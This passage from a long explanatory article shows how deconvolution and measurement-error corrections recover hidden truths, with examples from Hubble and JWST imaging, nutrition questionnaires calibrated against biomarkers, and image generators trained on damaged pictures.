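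| 1 | 70, 50 | 65, 55 | 1.23, 0.73 | 1.10, 0.85 |
| 2 | 77, 43 | 69, 51 | 1.16, 0.78 | 1.07, 0.88 |
| 10 | 96, 24 | 78, 42 | 1.02, 0.96 | 1.01, 0.97 |

Each step multiplies a positive guess by positive numbers, so the method never produces negative brightness. If the noise comes from the random arrival of photons, the method moves towards the scene that makes the recorded image most probable.

With enough steps, however, it fits the noise too. If the recorded values were 82 and 38, it would converge on 104 and 16, like the direct calculation. Astronomers therefore stop it early. From a uniform initial guess, the first step recovers a share of each wave equal to the square of the factor by which the blur shrinks that wave. This is 25 per cent of the difference for the 75/25 blur and 1 per cent for a 55/45 blur. Noise swamps the details that the blur has almost erased, and these details also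 take the most steps to appear, so stopping early leaves them close to the smooth initial guess.

The drawback is a systematic error. After ten steps in the example, the difference between the pixels is 72 or 73 instead of 80. With the 50/50 blur, the method would return whatever difference was in the initial guess, because any guess with the right total already fits the data.

*Regularisation* makes the preference for smoothness explicit. The program minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty on unlikely images, weighted by a number λ. *Image reconstruction with the JWST Interferometer* (Charles, Desdoigts and colleagues, 2025) describes several penalties, including *total variation*, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle but allows sharp edges. If λ is too small, noise remains, and if it is too large, the image becomes cartoonish. The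 penalty acts as a prior, and it alone determines the answer where the blur has erased the detail.

### What software recovered for Hubble

The 1993 repair gave astronomers an unusually direct test of deconvolution, because they could compare a corrected old image with a sharp new one. *Hubble Space Telescope Images of Magellanic Cloud Planetary Nebulae* makes this comparison for two shells of gas around dying stars. The astronomers had applied 50 Richardson–Lucy steps to the pre-repair images, and contour maps of the results showed "excellent agreement" with the direct images taken after the repair. For *The Scream*, by contrast, researchers had no measurements of the painting's colours in 1971.

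Some structure in more distant galaxies was visible even in the flawed images, but deconvolution brought out much more, according to *The current ability of HST to reveal morphological structure in medium-redshift galaxies*. Noise still limited how many deconvolution steps astronomers could use. *Hubble Space Telescope Planetary Camera Images of NGC 1316* reports that, for that galaxy, they stopped after 60 steps because further steps amplified the noise too much.

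Software could not restore the telescope's sensitivity to faint objects. *HST Image Restoration* estimates that the halo reduced sensitivity by about two magnitudes, so an object had to be about six times brighter to be detectable. Suppose 400 photons from a faint star fall on an area that also receives 10,000 photons from the sky. The total varies at random by about 100, so the star's signal is only about four times the random variation. If a good mirror concentrates the same 400 photons on a tenth of the area, the sky contributes 1,000 photons, the random variation is about 37, and the star's signal is about eleven times the variation. Deconvolution can move the star's light back to the centre, but it cannot separate the star's photons from the sky's.

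Astronomers also knew the point spread function only approximately. Hubble's structure expanded and contracted as its temperature changed, which shifted the focus. *Restoration of FOC Imaging* cites a test on perfect, noise-free data in which the assumed focus was wrong by only four micrometres. The restored image contained clear errors, and further steps made them worse. The restored images of the planetary nebulae barely changed with the choice of point spread function, but errors in the function mattered more when a faint object lay beside a very bright one, such as a galaxy around a quasar. *Current Challenges*, from a 1993 workshop on restoring Hubble images, lists these among the hardest cases, since a small error in the bright object's halo can exceed the faint object's light.

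The corrective optics solved the problem before the light reached the detector. Astronauts installed a new camera with its own correction and a device called COSTAR that corrected the light for three other instruments. NASA's *Hubble's Mirror Flaw* recounts that astronauts removed COSTAR in 2009 because all later instruments had built-in correction.

### Recovering a distribution from noisy measurements

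The same mathematics applies when researchers want to know how a quantity varies across a population but can measure it only with error. *On the Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Deconvolution Problem* (Fan, 1988) gives the example of an animal study in which researchers know when each animal died but not when its tumour appeared. The age at death, Y, is the age when the tumour appeared, X, plus the time between the tumour's appearance and death, U. The researchers want the distribution of X, and they assume that U is independent of X and has a known distribution.

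The probability of a given Y is the total over all pairs of X and U that add up to it. The density of Y (the curve that shows how common each value is) is therefore the density of X convolved with the density of U, which acts as the point spread function. Frequencies multiply as before:

φ_Y(t) = φ_X(t) φ_U(t).

Here φ(t), the *characteristic function*, gives the content of a density at frequency t. Researchers can estimate φ_Y from the data and divide by the known φ_U. Delaigle, in *Deconvolution kernel density estimation*, explains the most popular version, which Stefanski and Carroll published in 1990 and Carroll and Hall in 1988. It estimates the density of X as

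f(x) = (1/2π) ∫ e^(−itx) [φ̂_Y(t) w(t) / φ_U(t)] dt,

where φ̂_Y is the estimate from the data. The weight w(t) is close to 1 at frequencies where the data are reliable and falls to 0 elsewhere, so it does the same job as stopping Richardson–Lucy early.

#### Why Gaussian noise is so hard to remove

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the factor is

φ_U(t) = e^(−σ²t²/2),

which falls extremely fast as t rises. With n observations, the estimate of φ_Y has a random error of about 1/√n at most frequencies. Division turns this into e^(σ²t²/2)/√n. No density has a frequency content above 1, so the estimate is useless once the error reaches 1, which happens at

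t = √(log n)/σ.

The researchers therefore cannot recover detail much finer than σ/√(log n). If the density of X has two derivatives, the error from the missing detail is roughly proportional to the square of this width, or σ²/log n. To halve this error, they must square the number of observations.

Noise with a sharper distribution is easier to remove, because its factor falls more slowly. Delaigle's formulas give these rates for a density with two derivatives:

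| Noise in the measurements | Typical error shrinks like | Reduction from 1,000 to 1,000,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| None | n^(−2/5) | 16-fold |
| Laplace (a sharply peaked distribution) | n^(−2/9) | 4.6-fold |
| Gaussian | 1/log n | 2-fold |

Fan proved that no other method can improve on the logarithmic rate if the only assumption about X is this limited smoothness. The proof uses two densities that differ by a fine ripple. Gaussian noise flattens the ripple so much that n observations are not enough to tell which density is correct. Any method must then be wrong by at least half the height of the ripple in one of the two cases.

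Gaussian noise never multiplies a frequency by exactly zero, so the distribution of X is identifiable, whereas a 50/50 blur of two pixels erases the difference between them. But recovering fine detail can take so much data that this distinction hardly matters in practice.

Even so, Delaigle reports that the method works reasonably well on real problems. The rates don't account for the size of the noise, which matters a lot. By the formula above, halving σ doubles the range of usable frequencies. Doing the same with more data would require raising n to the fourth power, from a thousand observations to a trillion, so it is usually better to buy a more precise instrument. The error also shrinks faster if the density of X is very smooth, as many familiar densities are.

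When the noise distribution is unknown, researchers can estimate it from repeated measurements of the same individuals or from a separate sample of pure noise. Astronomers can similarly estimate a telescope's flaw by photographing a single distant star. They know its true image is a point, so they can attribute everything else in the picture to the instrument.

### A distortion without a formula

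The James Webb Space Telescope has an imaging mode for finding planets and other faint companions very close to stars. A mask with seven holes covers most of the mirror, and each pair of holes produces a pattern of stripes. Together the 21 patterns form an intricate point spread function, and a companion adds a faint, slightly shifted copy of it.

The mode performed up to ten times worse than expected. *AMIGO* (Desdoigts, Pope and colleagues, 2025) attributes this mainly to the *brighter-fatter effect* in the detector. As a pixel fills with electric charge, it pushes some of the incoming charge into its neighbours, so bright stars look wider than faint ones. The blur therefore depends on the scene and doesn't multiply each frequency by a fixed factor. Astronomers normally cancel an instrument's blur by dividing each frequency component of the target star's image by the same component of a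 reference star's image, but this fails if the two stars fill the pixels differently. Nobody had an accurate formula for the effect in this type of detector, or for reversing it.

Desdoigts and colleagues built a forward model of the whole instrument and used a neural network for the part they could not describe:

1. An optical model calculates the light that reaches the detector, given the shape of the mask, the errors in the mirror's surface and the focus.
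2. The detector model adds this light to the pixels in small steps of time. At each step, the network takes the charge already present and predicts how it distorts the area from which each pixel collects new charge.
3. The overlaps between these distorted areas and the pixels determine how much of the new charge goes to each pixel.
4. A model of the electronics converts the charge into the telescope's raw readings.

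A program compares the predicted readings with the real ones, calculates how each parameter affects the mismatch, and adjusts the optical parameters and the network together. As with Richardson–Lucy, this method needs no formula for reversing the distortion. The network has only 8,150 parameters because physical equations already model most of how the readings are produced.

The training data came mainly from one star, HD 41094, which the telescope observed in May 2024. The star is about a thousand light years away and has no known companions, so Desdoigts and colleagues could treat it as a point. It served the same purpose as the artificially aged paint in the work on smalt, except that its true appearance did not have to be measured separately. The telescope collected nearly 30 billion photons from it, in three colours and at five positions that differed by less than a pixel. It also read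 each pixel repeatedly during an exposure, which showed how the distortion grew as charge built up. The researchers checked the model on other single stars that they had not used to fit it.

#### The companions it detected

The team then applied the model to two systems whose companions astronomers already knew about:

| Companion | Separation from the star (arcseconds) | How many times fainter than the star |
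|---|---|---|
| AB Doradus C | 0.329 | about 55 |
| HD 206893 B, a brown dwarf | 0.197 | 1,000 to 2,100, depending on colour |
| HD 206893 c, a planet | 0.103 | 1,700 to 4,500, depending on colour |

HD 206893 is the more demanding test, because the GRAVITY instrument at the Very Large Telescope in Chile had already determined the companions' orbits to about a thousandth of an arcsecond. Existing software found only tentative signs of the brown dwarf, several hundredths of an arcsecond from its true position, and did not detect the planet. AMIGO detected both in each of the three colours. Its position for the brown dwarf agreed closely with GRAVITY's, while its position for the planet was off by about twice the estimated uncertainty. AMIGO could detect companions nearly as faint as the random arrival of photons allows, so little of the detector's systematic error can have remained in these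 observations.

### What stops the network from absorbing real signal

A network that could produce any pattern might model a planet's signal as a quirk of the detector, or the reverse. By the shift argument, no one could tell from the readings alone which was correct. Desdoigts and colleagues therefore restricted both the patterns the network can produce and the data it learns from.

The network can move charge only between nearby pixels and cannot create or destroy it. When the pixels are empty, it moves nothing. The researchers argue that a badly trained network would therefore produce a poor fit to the data, not a false planet. This argument is convincing for companions far from the star, since the network cannot carry charge that far. It is less convincing for the planet HD 206893 c, which lies within the group of pixels where charge moves most. There, a small error in the predicted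 movement could look like a change in the planet's position or brightness, and the researchers mention this as a possible cause of the discrepancy with GRAVITY.

The more important safeguard is that the network does not learn from the stars under investigation. Its parameters stay fixed after training on the single star HD 41094, so it cannot adapt to a companion. This safeguard depends on HD 41094 really being a point source. If it had an undetected companion, the network might learn part of that companion's light as a distortion and remove similar light from images of other stars. The checks on other single stars make a large error of this kind unlikely.

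The network could also compensate for mistakes in the optical model during training. To prevent this, the team retrained the network several times from new random starting values while keeping the best optical parameters. They also measured the sensitivity of individual pixels separately, from images of uniform light. One result suggests that the optical model learned the right physics. Documents and programs gave the width of the mask's holes as either 0.80 or 0.82 metres (as projected onto the main mirror), and the model converged to 0.80, which matched the manufacturing specification.

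Errors in the mirror's surface present a similar problem, because some of them change the stripes in the same way as real structure around a star. For small errors φ, the relation is approximately

measured pattern = true pattern + Jφ,

where the matrix J describes the effect of each mirror error. The team estimates the errors from a reference star, then chooses a matrix K for which KJ = 0 and multiplies both sides by it. The errors disappear from the equation, along with any part of the true pattern that they could have imitated. This gives up some real signal in order to avoid a false one.

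Charles and colleagues used AMIGO to make full images, and their results show when it is worthwhile to discard the ambiguous components. Part of the telescope's mirror moved between the observations of WR 137, a pair of stars with a plume of dust, and those of its reference star. The ordinary reconstruction was full of false speckles, but the version that discarded the ambiguous components showed the plume clearly. For Jupiter's moon Io, which has much more detail, discarding them removed too much information to produce a usable image. The ordinary reconstruction showed five known volcanoes in their expected places, but it also put a dark ring around each one, probably because the modelled point spread function was slightly wrong.

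The evidence is stronger for companions' positions than for their brightness. If the detector model removed a tenth of a planet's light, the planet would still appear in the right place, and GRAVITY's orbits would not reveal the loss. Desdoigts and colleagues say such biases remain possible until they can test the model on other well-understood systems. The network was also trained only on single points of light that filled the pixels to about half their capacity, so its predictions for brighter stars or extended objects are less certain. To extend the training data, the team has arranged observations of a bright, widely separated pair of stars, which fill many more pixels.

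## Estimating what people eat from questionnaires that understate it

Astronomers could calibrate a telescope on a single star because they knew what a star should look like, but nutrition researchers have few such references. To learn whether a nutrient affects disease, they follow tens or hundreds of thousands of people for years, and in groups that large they usually have to rely on what people say they eat. The target is each person's usual intake. The proxy, reported intake, is usually too low because people forget snacks, misjudge portions and leave out foods they feel they shouldn't have eaten.

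*Dietary assessment methods in epidemiological research* (Naska, Lagiou and Lagiou, 2017) describes two methods as dominant. In a *food frequency questionnaire*, people report how often they eat each food on a list, typically over the past year. In a *24-hour recall*, they report everything they ate the day before.

Deconvolution, as in the tumour example, recovers the distribution of a badly measured quantity. Nutrition researchers more often want to know how much a health outcome changes with intake, which is the slope of a line.

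### Classical and Berkson error

Write T for a person's true usual intake and Q for the reported intake. With *classical error*, the record scatters around the truth:

Q = T + ε, where ε is independent of T.

A single day's recall has this kind of error if people eat more than usual on some days and less on others. With *Berkson error*, the truth scatters around the record:

T = Q + ε, where ε is independent of Q.

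Suppose a care home serves every resident 80 grams of protein a day and a researcher records 80 grams for each. Some residents leave food on the plate and others take seconds, so their true intakes vary around the recorded figure.

The two equations look alike but affect a slope differently. Let the outcome be Y = α₀ + α₁T + e, where e is unrelated to intake or to the errors in the reports. A researcher who fits a line to Y and Q obtains the slope

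cov(Y, Q)/var(Q) = α₁ × cov(T, Q)/var(Q) = λα₁.

The number λ is the *attenuation factor*. With classical error, the covariance of T and Q is the variance of true intake, σ_T², and the variance of Q is σ_T² + σ_ε². Therefore

λ = σ_T²/(σ_T² + σ_ε²),

which is less than 1. The people with the highest reports include many whose reports happened to be too high, so their true intakes, and their health, differ from other people's by less than the reports suggest. With Berkson error, cov(T, Q) equals var(Q), so λ is 1. The slope is then correct on average, although less precise.

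Studies of disease usually report a relative risk, such as a doubling of risk between low and high intake. Attenuation multiplies the logarithm of the relative risk by a factor λ, so a true relative risk of 2 appears as 2^λ, which is 1.32 if λ is 0.4 and 1.15 if λ is 0.2. Weaker associations also take more people to detect. In *A comparison of a food frequency questionnaire with a 24-hour recall*, Schatzkin, Kipnis and colleagues (2003) calculate that if researchers plan a study for a factor of 0.4 and the true factor is 0.2, the study will have a quarter of the participants it needs.

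### Why averaging repeated questionnaires does not help much

Classical error is random, so asking people again and averaging their answers would eventually remove it. To describe real questionnaires, Schatzkin and colleagues add systematic error:

Q = β₀ + β₁T + r + ε.

The constant β₀ shifts everyone's report equally and does not change the slope. If everyone understated their intake by exactly a quarter, the questionnaire would still rank people correctly. The factor β₁ is usually below 1, so reported intake rises less than true intake does. The term r is a bias that stays with each person, such as a habit of leaving out alcohol. It averages zero across people, but repeating the questionnaire does not average it out for any one person. Only ε changes from one questionnaire to the next.

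If researchers average k questionnaires per person, the attenuation factor becomes

λ = β₁σ_T² / (β₁²σ_T² + σ_r² + σ_ε²/k).

Averaging shrinks the last term but leaves σ_r² unchanged. Suppose true intake has a variance of 1, the random error has a variance of 1.5, and each extra unit of intake raises some health measure by 10 points. The table compares a questionnaire with only this random error to one that also has β₁ = 0.5 and σ_r² = 3.

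| Questionnaires averaged | Slope with classical error only | Slope with systematic error too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 1.38 |
| 12 | 8.9 | 1.48 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 1.54 |

In the last column, the slope improves with each repetition but converges on 1.54 instead of 10. Researchers can't fix this by estimating the random error from the repetitions and correcting for it. Of the total variance of 4.75 in single reports, 3.25 is stable from one questionnaire to the next. A researcher who assumes classical error would treat all the stable variance as real variation in diet, set λ to 3.25/4.75, or 0.68, and correct the slope from 1.05 to 1.54 again.

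The flattening by itself would make the estimated slope too steep. With β₁ = 0.5, reported intakes would span half the true range, and the slope would come out at 20, twice the correct value. Here the other errors are large enough to outweigh this effect.

### Measuring intake from water and urine

Researchers need a measurement whose errors do not depend on memory or embarrassment. For energy, they use *doubly labelled water*, which contains heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The heavy hydrogen leaves the body as water, while the heavy oxygen leaves as both water and carbon dioxide. Researchers compare how quickly the two disappear from the urine to calculate how much carbon dioxide a person produces, and from that how much energy the person burns. If the person's weight is stable, this equals the energy eaten.

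Protein is the main source of nitrogen in the diet, and about 81 per cent of the nitrogen people eat leaves in their urine. Protein is 16 per cent nitrogen, so ten grams of nitrogen in a day's urine implies that the person ate 10/0.81 × 6.25, or about 77 grams of protein. Schatzkin and colleagues gave participants tablets of a harmless traceable substance on the days they collected urine. They discarded a sample if it contained less than 70 per cent of the substance, because they concluded that the person had missed some of the collection.

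These are *recovery biomarkers*, biological measurements that have a known quantitative relation to intake. Naska and colleagues note that only a few exist, with urinary potassium as another example. Their value is easy to see in the error model. If M = T + ν, where ν is independent of T and of the errors in Q, then

cov(M, Q)/var(Q) = β₁σ_T²/var(Q) = λ.

So one biomarker measurement per person in a sample is enough to estimate the attenuation factor, even if the biomarker is noisy. In the example, the estimate would be 0.5/4.75, or about 0.105.

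Biomarkers are expensive, and researchers have often used food diaries or recalls as the reference instead. This works badly if the same people distort both. Write the recall as F = β_F T + s + u, with its own flattening, personal bias and random error. Then

cov(F, Q)/var(Q) = [β_F β₁σ_T² + cov(r, s)]/var(Q).

Suppose β_F is 0.6, s has a variance of 1, and the two personal biases have a correlation of 0.5. The estimated attenuation factor is then 0.25 instead of 0.105. Dividing the observed slope by this factor gives 4.3, still less than half the true slope. The correlated biases are like those of the two essay markers who learned from the same strict teacher.

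Real reports do share such biases. *Empirical evidence of correlated biases in dietary assessment* analyses a study of 160 women in Cambridge, England, who completed both kinds of report and gave biomarker samples. Allowing for shared biases, which the standard approach ignored, implied 51 per cent more attenuation and a need for studies 2.3 times as large.

### What the validation studies found

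The Observing Protein and Energy Nutrition (OPEN) study tested both methods on 261 men and 223 women aged 40 to 69 in Maryland in 1999 and 2000. Researchers asked each participant to complete a 36-page food frequency questionnaire and a 24-hour recall, and to repeat both about three months later. Participants also drank doubly labelled water and collected their urine for two full days.

Schatzkin and colleagues found that the questionnaire understated median energy intake by 30 to 40 per cent, and the recall by 10 to 20 per cent. The attenuation factors were more troubling:

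| What researchers want to measure | One questionnaire | One recall | Four recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy or protein | 0.04–0.16 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.20–0.37 |
| Share of energy from protein | 0.3–0.4 | 0.15–0.25 | 0.35–0.50 |

With a factor of 0.1, a true relative risk of 2 would appear as only 1.07. Repeating the questionnaire raised the factor for total energy and protein to only 0.08–0.19, as expected under the model when personal biases are large. For these quantities, the variance of the questionnaire's personal bias was three to five times that of true intake. Schatzkin and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use the questionnaire to relate total energy or protein to disease.

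It did better on protein's share of energy, probably because some biases cancel in a ratio. A person who underreports every food by a quarter still reports the right proportions. The biases did not cancel completely, because people left out a larger fraction of their energy than of their protein, so the reports slightly overstated protein's share.

The OPEN participants were volunteers from one suburban county. The biomarkers covered two weeks while the questionnaire asked about a year, so some of the apparent error could be real change in diet. But the Validation Studies Pooling Project, which combined five large American studies that used recovery biomarkers, also found large errors. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-reports in these data explained less than 10 per cent of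 the variation in true energy intake. With error this large, a study needs more than ten times as many people as it would with perfect measurements. Naska and colleagues report that the pooled analysis also confirmed the benefits of repeating recalls and adjusting for total energy.

#### Understatement in the United Kingdom

Venables, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement error in total energy intake in the United Kingdom*, compared the energy intake reported in food diaries with energy use measured by doubly labelled water for 770 participants in the National Diet and Nutrition Survey. The participants kept diaries for up to four days, in 2008–2011 or 2013–2015. They understated their energy intake by 27 per cent on average, with little change between the two periods. The gap was 11 per cent for children aged 4 to 10, whose parents helped with the diaries, and 34 per cent for people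 aged 16 to 49. Males understated their intake by more calories than females, but not by a larger proportion of the energy they used.

The error also grew with body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). For each extra unit, the reported share of true energy intake fell by about 1.7 percentage points. Suppose someone with an index of 22 eats 2,300 kilocalories a day and reports 80 per cent of it, or 1,840. By this trend, someone with an index of 32 would report 63 per cent, or about 1,700 kilocalories if they ate 2,700. In the diaries, the heavier person would appear to eat less despite eating more. Error that depends on the outcome can therefore reverse an association as well as weaken it.

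Venables and colleagues found no link between under-reporting and ethnicity, education or income, but only 53 participants were not white, too few to rule out a link with ethnicity. The energy measurement also began an average of nine days after the diary ended. If people ate less while keeping the diary, their records were more accurate than the comparison suggests, but still a poor guide to their usual diet. The survey does not correct its published nutrient figures, because doubly labelled water shows that energy is missing but not which foods people left out.

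Photographing meals reduces reliance on memory but introduces other systematic errors. Mai, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing bias and enhancing equity in AI-enabled precision nutrition*, report that food-recognition apps have understated the energy in some Asian mixed dishes by as much as 76 per cent. Such dishes are scarce in the apps' training images.

### Regression calibration

*Regression calibration* uses reference data from a small group to correct the reports of a much larger one:

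1. In a subgroup, measure a biomarker M as well as the reported intake Q and characteristics Z, such as age and body mass index.
2. Find the line that best predicts the biomarker from the other two: M ≈ a + bQ + cZ.
3. Use this line to predict the intake of everyone in the main study.
4. Estimate how the outcome changes with predicted intake, keeping Z in the model.
5. Repeat the whole calculation on random resamples of both groups to see how uncertain the answer is.

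The method works by turning the error into Berkson error, where true intakes scatter around the predictions. This scatter does not flatten the fitted line. Without Z, the method amounts to dividing the observed slope by λ. In the example, 1.05/0.105 gives the true slope of 10.

The correction also magnifies uncertainty. If the subgroup is small and its estimate of λ could plausibly range from 0.075 to 0.135, the corrected slope could range from 14 down to 7.8. The correction does not make a weak association easier to detect, because it enlarges the random error along with the slope.

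Three assumptions matter most. The biomarker's error must be unrelated to true intake and to the errors in the reports. The reports must add no information about the outcome beyond that in true intake and Z. This assumption would fail in a study of obesity if heavier people understate more. The calibration line must also be the same in the main study as in the subgroup.

Researchers also need to correct for errors in the variables they adjust for. Suppose, as in an example from Zoh and colleagues, that salt raises blood pressure and energy intake does not, but people who eat more salt also consume more energy. Energy intake will then appear to raise blood pressure. Adjusting for true salt intake would remove this false association. If only 40 per cent of the variation in reported salt comes from true intake, adjusting for the reports leaves 60 per cent of the false covariance. A larger study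 does not reduce the remaining covariance, but makes it more likely to be statistically significant.

### Instrumental variables

An *instrumental variable*, V, can correct for error without measuring anyone's intake accurately. It must be related to true intake, unrelated to the errors in the reports, and related to the outcome only through intake. The estimated slope is

cov(Y, V)/cov(Q, V).

With classical error, the numerator is α₁cov(T, V) and the denominator is cov(T, V), so the result is α₁.

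One candidate is the gene for lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Naska and colleagues mention that some variants of it can stand in for milk consumption. Suppose adults with one variant report drinking 40 grams more milk a day than other adults, and score 2 points higher on some health measure. The estimated effect of milk is then 2/40, or 0.05 points per gram. Random errors in the reports average out within each genetic group. But the estimate would be wrong if the variant affected health in another way, or were more common in a population whose diet differed in other respects. It would also be very imprecise if the two groups drank almost the same amount.

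A second copy of the same questionnaire is a poor instrument because it repeats each person's bias. In the running example, it would again give 1.54. Using a gene or biomarker unrelated to the personal biases as the instrument would remove their effect, but not the flattening. The denominator would then be β₁cov(T, V), and the estimated slope would be α₁/β₁, or 20.

### When the data alone determine the line

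Can researchers recover the slope with no biomarker or instrument at all? Suppose that Q = T + ε and Y = α₀ + α₁T + e, with T and the two errors independent. If all three follow normal distributions, the data reveal only the averages, the two variances and the covariance. The averages don't help to determine the slope. The other three numbers must determine four unknowns: the slope, the variance of true intake and the variances of the two errors. For instance, if both recorded variables have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, all of these accounts fit perfectly:

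| Slope | Variance of true intake | Error variance in reports | Error variance in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The statistician Olav Reiersøl showed in 1950 that this ambiguity depends on true intake being normally distributed. If the errors are normal and the slope is not zero, the slope is identifiable if and only if true intake is not normally distributed.

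A skewed distribution shows why. Let q and y be the recorded values minus their averages, and let κ be the average cube of true intake around its own average. Independent errors drop out of the following averages:

E[q²y] = α₁κ and E[qy²] = α₁²κ.

Dividing the second by the first gives α₁, provided that κ is not zero.

This seldom helps much in practice. Averages of cubes are very sensitive to a few extreme values, so the estimate can need a very large sample. Researchers also tend to remove the skewness on purpose, as Schatzkin and colleagues did when they took logarithms of energy and protein partly to make the data closer to normal.

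The theorem also assumes that reports rise one for one with true intake. If they rise half as fast, the same calculation gives 20 instead of 10. Researchers cannot detect this from any amount of data on Q and Y, because half the variation in intake and twice the slope would produce identical records. They need to measure intake in real units to determine the scale.

### The dispute over reference measures

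Most nutrients have no recovery biomarker, so researchers have to use measurements that are only loosely tied to intake. Vitamin C in the blood, for example, rises with fruit and vegetable consumption but has no fixed relation to the amount eaten. *Using surrogate biomarkers to improve measurement error models in nutritional epidemiology* corrects reports from more than 25,000 people in Norfolk, England, using their blood vitamin C. The correction required assumptions about whether food records rise one for one with true intake, and whether a person's repeated vitamin C measurements share an error. Changing these assumptions could greatly change the estimated attenuation.

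#### Biomarkers from feeding studies

Another approach is to feed people known amounts of food and look for chemical traces of what they ate. Prentice, Tinker and colleagues (2026), in *Biomarkers for dietary fatty acid densities among postmenopausal United States females*, used a study in which 153 women near Seattle ate food from a research kitchen for two weeks. The meals imitated each woman's usual diet, so the diets varied about as much as they normally would. The researchers measured more than a thousand substances in blood and urine and searched for combinations of up to 15 variables that predicted the fat content of the diet.

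They fitted each equation on half the women and tested it on the other half, 100 times. On average the equations explained 46 per cent of the variation in saturated fat (as a proportion of energy), 53 per cent in polyunsaturated fat and 12 per cent in total fat. Adding the women's own questionnaire answers to the saturated-fat equation improved it by less than one percentage point.

Prentice and colleagues assume that true intake equals the biomarker value plus independent noise. This is Berkson error, so if the assumption holds, the biomarkers will give nearly unbiased associations with disease despite explaining only about half of the variation.

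The assumption is easier to defend inside the feeding study than outside it. Some of the chosen blood fats may reflect how the body makes and stores fat as well as what a person eats. If an undiagnosed illness such as diabetes alters that process, the biomarker could be associated with the illness even among women with identical diets. The equations also might not fit other people, because they come from a group that was 95 per cent white, all postmenopausal and mostly college-educated.

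#### Carbon isotopes and sugar

People may be especially reluctant to report added sugar. Maize and sugar cane contain slightly more of the heavy isotope carbon-13 than most other food plants. So people who consume a lot of corn syrup and cane sugar tend to have more carbon-13 in their blood, particularly in the amino acid alanine, which the body makes partly from sugar.

Louie (2026), in *Carbon Isotope Ratios as Biomarkers for Added Sugar Intake*, argues that researchers cannot adequately correct the carbon isotope marker. It misses sugar from beets, which supply about 45 per cent of American sugar, and it also responds to tortillas and to meat from animals that ate maize. To separate these sources, researchers would have to ask people how much maize and meat they eat, which brings back the self-reports they wanted to avoid. Louie adds that if people could report those foods accurately,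 they could probably report sugar accurately too.

That last step is doubtful, because a person might hide sweets but have no reason to hide tortillas. Some of the evidence Louie cites also weakens the charge of circularity. In a feeding study of 145 women, where researchers knew the true intakes, three amino acids combined with body weight, physical activity and smoking explained 37 per cent of the variation in added sugar intake. The result was unrelated to how much meat the women ate, and the correction required no dietary self-reports.

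Louie's case is stronger on whether a calibration can transfer between populations. In four pooled studies, the slope relating the alanine marker to added sugar ranged from 0.34 to 1.75. All the studies in the reviews Louie cites took place in the United States, and even there the relation must have changed over time, because corn syrup grew from under 1 per cent of sweeteners in 1970 to about 40 per cent in 2000. A person in 1970 and a person in 2000 who ate the same amount of sugar could have had quite different carbon ratios.

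Doubly labelled water does not have this problem, because its link to energy depends on physiology, not on where a country gets its sugar. Louie accepts that the carbon marker could still be useful in a trial that cuts out drinks sweetened with corn syrup. If each person keeps eating the same amount of maize and meat, which also affect the marker, the change in the marker comes mainly from the sugar.

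## Image generators trained only on damaged images

Nutrition researchers need biomarkers because they have no formula for how people misreport their diets, but researchers who train image generators often know exactly how their training images were damaged, sometimes because they caused the damage themselves. An image generator is a model that produces new pictures resembling its training data, so if the training pictures have missing pixels, its output normally does too. The target is the distribution of clean images, meaning which pictures occur and how often. A generator can sometimes learn this distribution even though nobody could repair the damaged pictures individually.

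Training only on damaged images is most useful where clean images are scarce. A cleaner X-ray requires a higher dose of radiation, for example, and no instrument can take a complete set of measurements of a black hole.

### Comparing damaged images with damaged images

Bora, Price and Dimakis (2018), in *AmbientGAN*, adapted an older kind of generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell these from real ones. AmbientGAN adds one step:

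1. The generator produces a complete image.
2. A program damages this image at random, using the known degradation process.
3. The discriminator compares the result with real damaged images.
4. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to prevent this.

If training succeeds, the generator's images, once the program has damaged them, have the same distribution as the real records. Bora and colleagues prove that the undamaged images then have the correct distribution too, provided that only one clean distribution could have produced the records.

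### Random damage and fixed damage

Images with only two pixels, each black or white, show when this condition holds. In one population, both pixels are white in half the images and black in the other half. In the other, each pixel is white half the time, regardless of its neighbour. Hidden pixels appear black. The table gives the share of each kind of record under three kinds of damage.

| Damage | Clean pixels | Both white | Only left white | Only right white | Both black |
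|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides each pixel half the time, independently | match | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| | independent | 1/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 9/16 |
| Always hides the right pixel | match | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| | independent | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Hides one pixel per image, chosen at random | match | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| | independent | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

When the damage hides each pixel independently, the records determine the clean distribution. In the first row, a record is all white only if the clean image was all white and the damage left both pixels intact, which it does a quarter of the time. Since 1/8 of the records are all white, all-white images make up 4 × 1/8, or half, of the population. A quarter of these images lose only their right pixel, which accounts for the 1/8 of records with only the left pixel white, so no clean image has only its left pixel white.

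When the damage always hides the right pixel, the two populations produce identical records, so more images would not help. The same is true when it hides one of the two pixels at random. Each pixel is then visible in half the images, so the records show how often each is white, but the two pixels are never visible in the same image. Identifying the whole distribution without further assumptions requires every group of pixels to be visible together in some images. In the school example, where the two scanners blank opposite margins, the scans would show what each margin contains but not which left margins go with which right ones.

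Designers also need to know the correct rate of damage unless the records mark which pixels are missing. If they assumed a rate of 40 per cent in the first row, the same calculation would imply that about 14 per cent of clean images have one white and one black pixel. The generator would then produce such images, although no clean images look like that.

Bora and colleagues prove that the clean distribution is identifiable for images of any size if the damage hides each pixel independently with a probability p below 1. The proof relies on an image with n pixels having a nonzero chance, (1 − p)ⁿ, of escaping all damage. For a small image of 784 pixels with p = 0.5, this chance is about 1 in 10²³⁶. The number of training images that guarantees a good result grows at least as fast as the inverse square of this chance, so the guarantee has no practical use. Real generators need far fewer images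 because photographs are much more regular than arbitrary patterns of pixels.

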